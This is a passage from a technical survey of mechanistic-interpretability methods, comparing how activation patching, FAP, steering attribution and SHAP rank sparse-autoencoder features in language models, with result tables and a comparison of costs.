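Activation patching has the best result on IOI for Gemma at 50 features, but it barely improves after that. Most single swaps have no effect, so it soon runs out of features to rank.

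Whether synergy is worth using depends on how much work it takes to label features compared with measuring them. On IOI, FAP-Synergy with 50 features does about as well as plain FAP or relevance patching with 75, so a third fewer features need labelling with a language model. But each feature near the cut-off needs extra measurements, one for the feature alone and eight for its pairs. Very small sets can also lose part of the mechanism. On the prompt about Arthur and Ruby, both versions of FAP keep a feature for the "and" that joins the two names when they select 100 features, but drop it when they select 50.

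### A second measure, and a missing baseline

Chen and colleagues also report *faithfulness* on IOI for the three gradient-like methods. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right name that the selected features recover, scaled so that the fully corrupted run scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

| Features selected by | Llama: 50 / 100 / 200 | Gemma: 50 / 100 / 200 |
|---|---|---|
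| Relevance patching | 0.15 / 0.22 / 0.37 | 0.26 / 0.35 / 0.54 |
| FAP | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.29 / 0.39 / 0.55 |
| FAP-Synergy | 0.30 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.34 / 0.40 / 0.55 |
| *Standard deviation* | 0.15–0.22 | 0.38–0.60 |

In their text, the researchers credit plain FAP with 0.30 on Llama at 50 features, but in their table that figure belongs to FAP-Synergy.

On Llama with 50 features, relevance patching and FAP have nearly the same KL divergence, but FAP recovers almost twice as much of the preference for the right name. Two sets of features can therefore reproduce the model's overall predictions about equally well, while one is worse at reproducing the choice a researcher wants to explain. On Gemma with 50 or 100 features, the spread is larger than every average, so the selected features probably favour the wrong name on some prompts.

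Chen and colleagues did not compare FAP with node influence. FAP beat activation size, but so did influence in Ameisen and colleagues' ablations, so this result doesn't show that FAP would beat influence. The tests also differ, because Chen and colleagues asked which features are enough to reproduce an answer when the rest are removed, while Ameisen and colleagues removed one feature and kept the rest.

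Friedman and Song use rankings of all nodes by influence and by activation as baselines in their patching experiments. Their own scores measure how editing a fact in the model changed the nodes, so the experiments test which score best locates an edit.

### Following an intervention from start to finish

A gradient describes the model at one point, but an intervention can move the model far from that point. *Steering attribution*, a score from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), adds up gradients along the path from that point to the model's state after the intervention. The paper examines whether a model can detect when researchers add a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to its residual stream. The researchers ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model sometimes answers "Yes" after an injection and never does without one.

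Let $s$ be the strength of the injection, $A_f$ a feature's activation, $L$ the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits, and $\Delta L$ the total change in $L$. The importance of the feature is

$$\frac{1}{\Delta L}\int_0^{s} \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_f}\,\frac{\partial A_f}{\partial s'}\,ds'$$

The first of the two derivatives measures how much the feature affects the answer, and the other measures how strongly the feature responds to the injection. To score highly, a feature needs both. If the features and error terms cover everything that passes through a layer, their scores in that layer add up to 1.

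Suppose a feature that promotes "No" starts with an activation of 6, falls by 2 for each unit of injection strength, and lowers $L$ by 0.5 per unit of activation. Its activation reaches zero at a strength of 3, so if the injection goes up to 4, a gradient taken at the end gives the feature no credit. A gradient taken at the start credits it with 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 4 units. The integral gives the correct value, 0.5 × 6 = 3. An ordinary attribution graph of the steered run would leave the feature out because it is inactive in that run.

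The real model has features like this, which the researchers call gates. Steering attribution identified layer 45 as the most important MLP layer. For "bread", it also identified a gate in that layer that responds to text just before an emphatic "no". Other experiments had already shown that layer 45 and the gates matter. Resetting layer 45's MLP output to its average value in runs without an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, a larger drop than for any other layer. Resetting up to 200 gates lowered it from 39.5% to 10.1%.

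The researchers had found the gates by ranking features by their direct effects on the logits, which are equivalent to direct edges in a graph. The same ranking failed for features that promote "Yes", since changing the top 200 of those had no measurable effect on detection.

No ranking could single out a handful of important features further upstream, because hundreds of thousands of weak features respond to different injected concepts and suppress the gates together. The researchers had to reset 441,000 of them to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

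Steering attribution takes about as much compute as four forward passes for each step along the path, however many features there are. Computing edges between features takes further passes. The score agrees with other experiments on the most important layer and its leading gate, but this doesn't show how well it ranks the rest. It also requires an intervention whose strength researchers can vary, which an ordinary prompt doesn't provide.

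### Shapley values and the October 2026 test

*Shapley values* handle redundancy better than single ablations. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. If either of two features is enough for an output of 1, ablating one alone changes nothing. Each still gets a Shapley value of 0.5, because it adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second.

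Two independent features that each contribute 0.5 would get the same values, so the score doesn't show that the first pair is redundant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes extensions that score sets of features to detect such redundancy.

SHAP is a popular family of methods for computing Shapley values. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested it on sparse autoencoder features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to judge film reviews from the feature activations, and computed SHAP scores for both. Then they changed 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured the effect on the difference between the logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

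The SHAP scores predicted the size of the effects weakly and their direction not at all:

| Score | Rank correlation with size of effect | Rank correlation with direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Only the correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 were statistically significant. None remained significant when the researchers repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features and corrected for the number of tests, although it is easy to miss a real effect with sets that small.

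For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based scores correlated with one another (0.42 to 0.80) far more strongly than with the interventions, so agreement between two scores is poor evidence that either is right.

The scores also detected additions better than removals. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause of praise or criticism to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features whose activation had changed from randomly chosen ones with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was only 0.52 when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word.

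This test provides little evidence about node influence, because the SHAP scores explained the classifiers' outputs, while the interventions changed GPT-2. A feature can help a classifier recognise praise without affecting which word GPT-2 predicts next. Node influence, FAP and steering attribution all start from the model's own output, so they avoid this mismatch.

### When single scores don't add up

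Researchers usually rank features by their individual scores and then treat the top-ranked features as a mechanism. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that the effect of patching several components together includes a term for every pair and larger subset of them, so even perfectly accurate scores for individual components may not predict the combined effect.

These terms can be large. *Conditional Co-Ablation* examines the attention heads known to perform the IOI task. Removing the three main heads changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, because backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well, for eleven heads in all, changed it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the heads' separate effects (0.67). For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum of the separate effects.

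Patching one component at a time can also miss components that matter only in combination. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), three of the ten GPT-2 heads studied on IOI had almost no effect alone but a substantial effect in pairs.

Another approach is to score whole sets from the start. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces a method that learns which sets of components to try. It also proposes scoring a set by how much patching it reduces performance on a task, with a penalty if performance on other tasks drops too. This score would help with large interventions on features, which can remove an answer just by disturbing the model. But these studies used attention heads or similar components, and searching for sets is much harder among the thousands of features active on one prompt.

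### Costs and assumptions compared

| Score | What it needs | Computation | Signs | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node influence | one prompt | a backward pass for each feature traced | discarded | no |
| Activation patching | two prompts | a forward pass for each feature | kept | only if researchers patch sets |
| Attribution or relevance patching | two prompts | two forward passes, one backward | kept | no |
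| FAP | two prompts | a few passes | kept until the final ranking | no |
| FAP-Synergy | two prompts | the same, plus runs for pairs | kept until the final ranking | some pairs near the cut-off |
| Steering attribution | an adjustable intervention | about four passes per step | kept | no separate score |
| SHAP | a set of background examples | little for a linear model, potentially a lot for others | kept | averaged into single scores |

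Node influence is the only one of these scores that works from a single ordinary prompt, which matters when a question has no natural counterpart, as with most of the agent failures that Tan and colleagues examined. If only a ranking is needed, node influence takes far more computation than attribution patching, since a graph can take thousands of backward passes and attribution patching takes one. But the graph also shows the paths between features, which a list of patching scores does not.

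Researchers can also combine a score that takes little compute with a more reliable one. Kramár and colleagues rank nodes by attribution patching, then verify them with activation patching, starting from the top. To check for missed nodes, they patch random subsets of the remaining nodes and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given node with that of subsets that don't. If the averages barely differ, the node's own effect is probably small. The same procedure would work with node influence as the first step, but the check assumes that effects roughly add up, and redundant transcoder features could violate that assumption.
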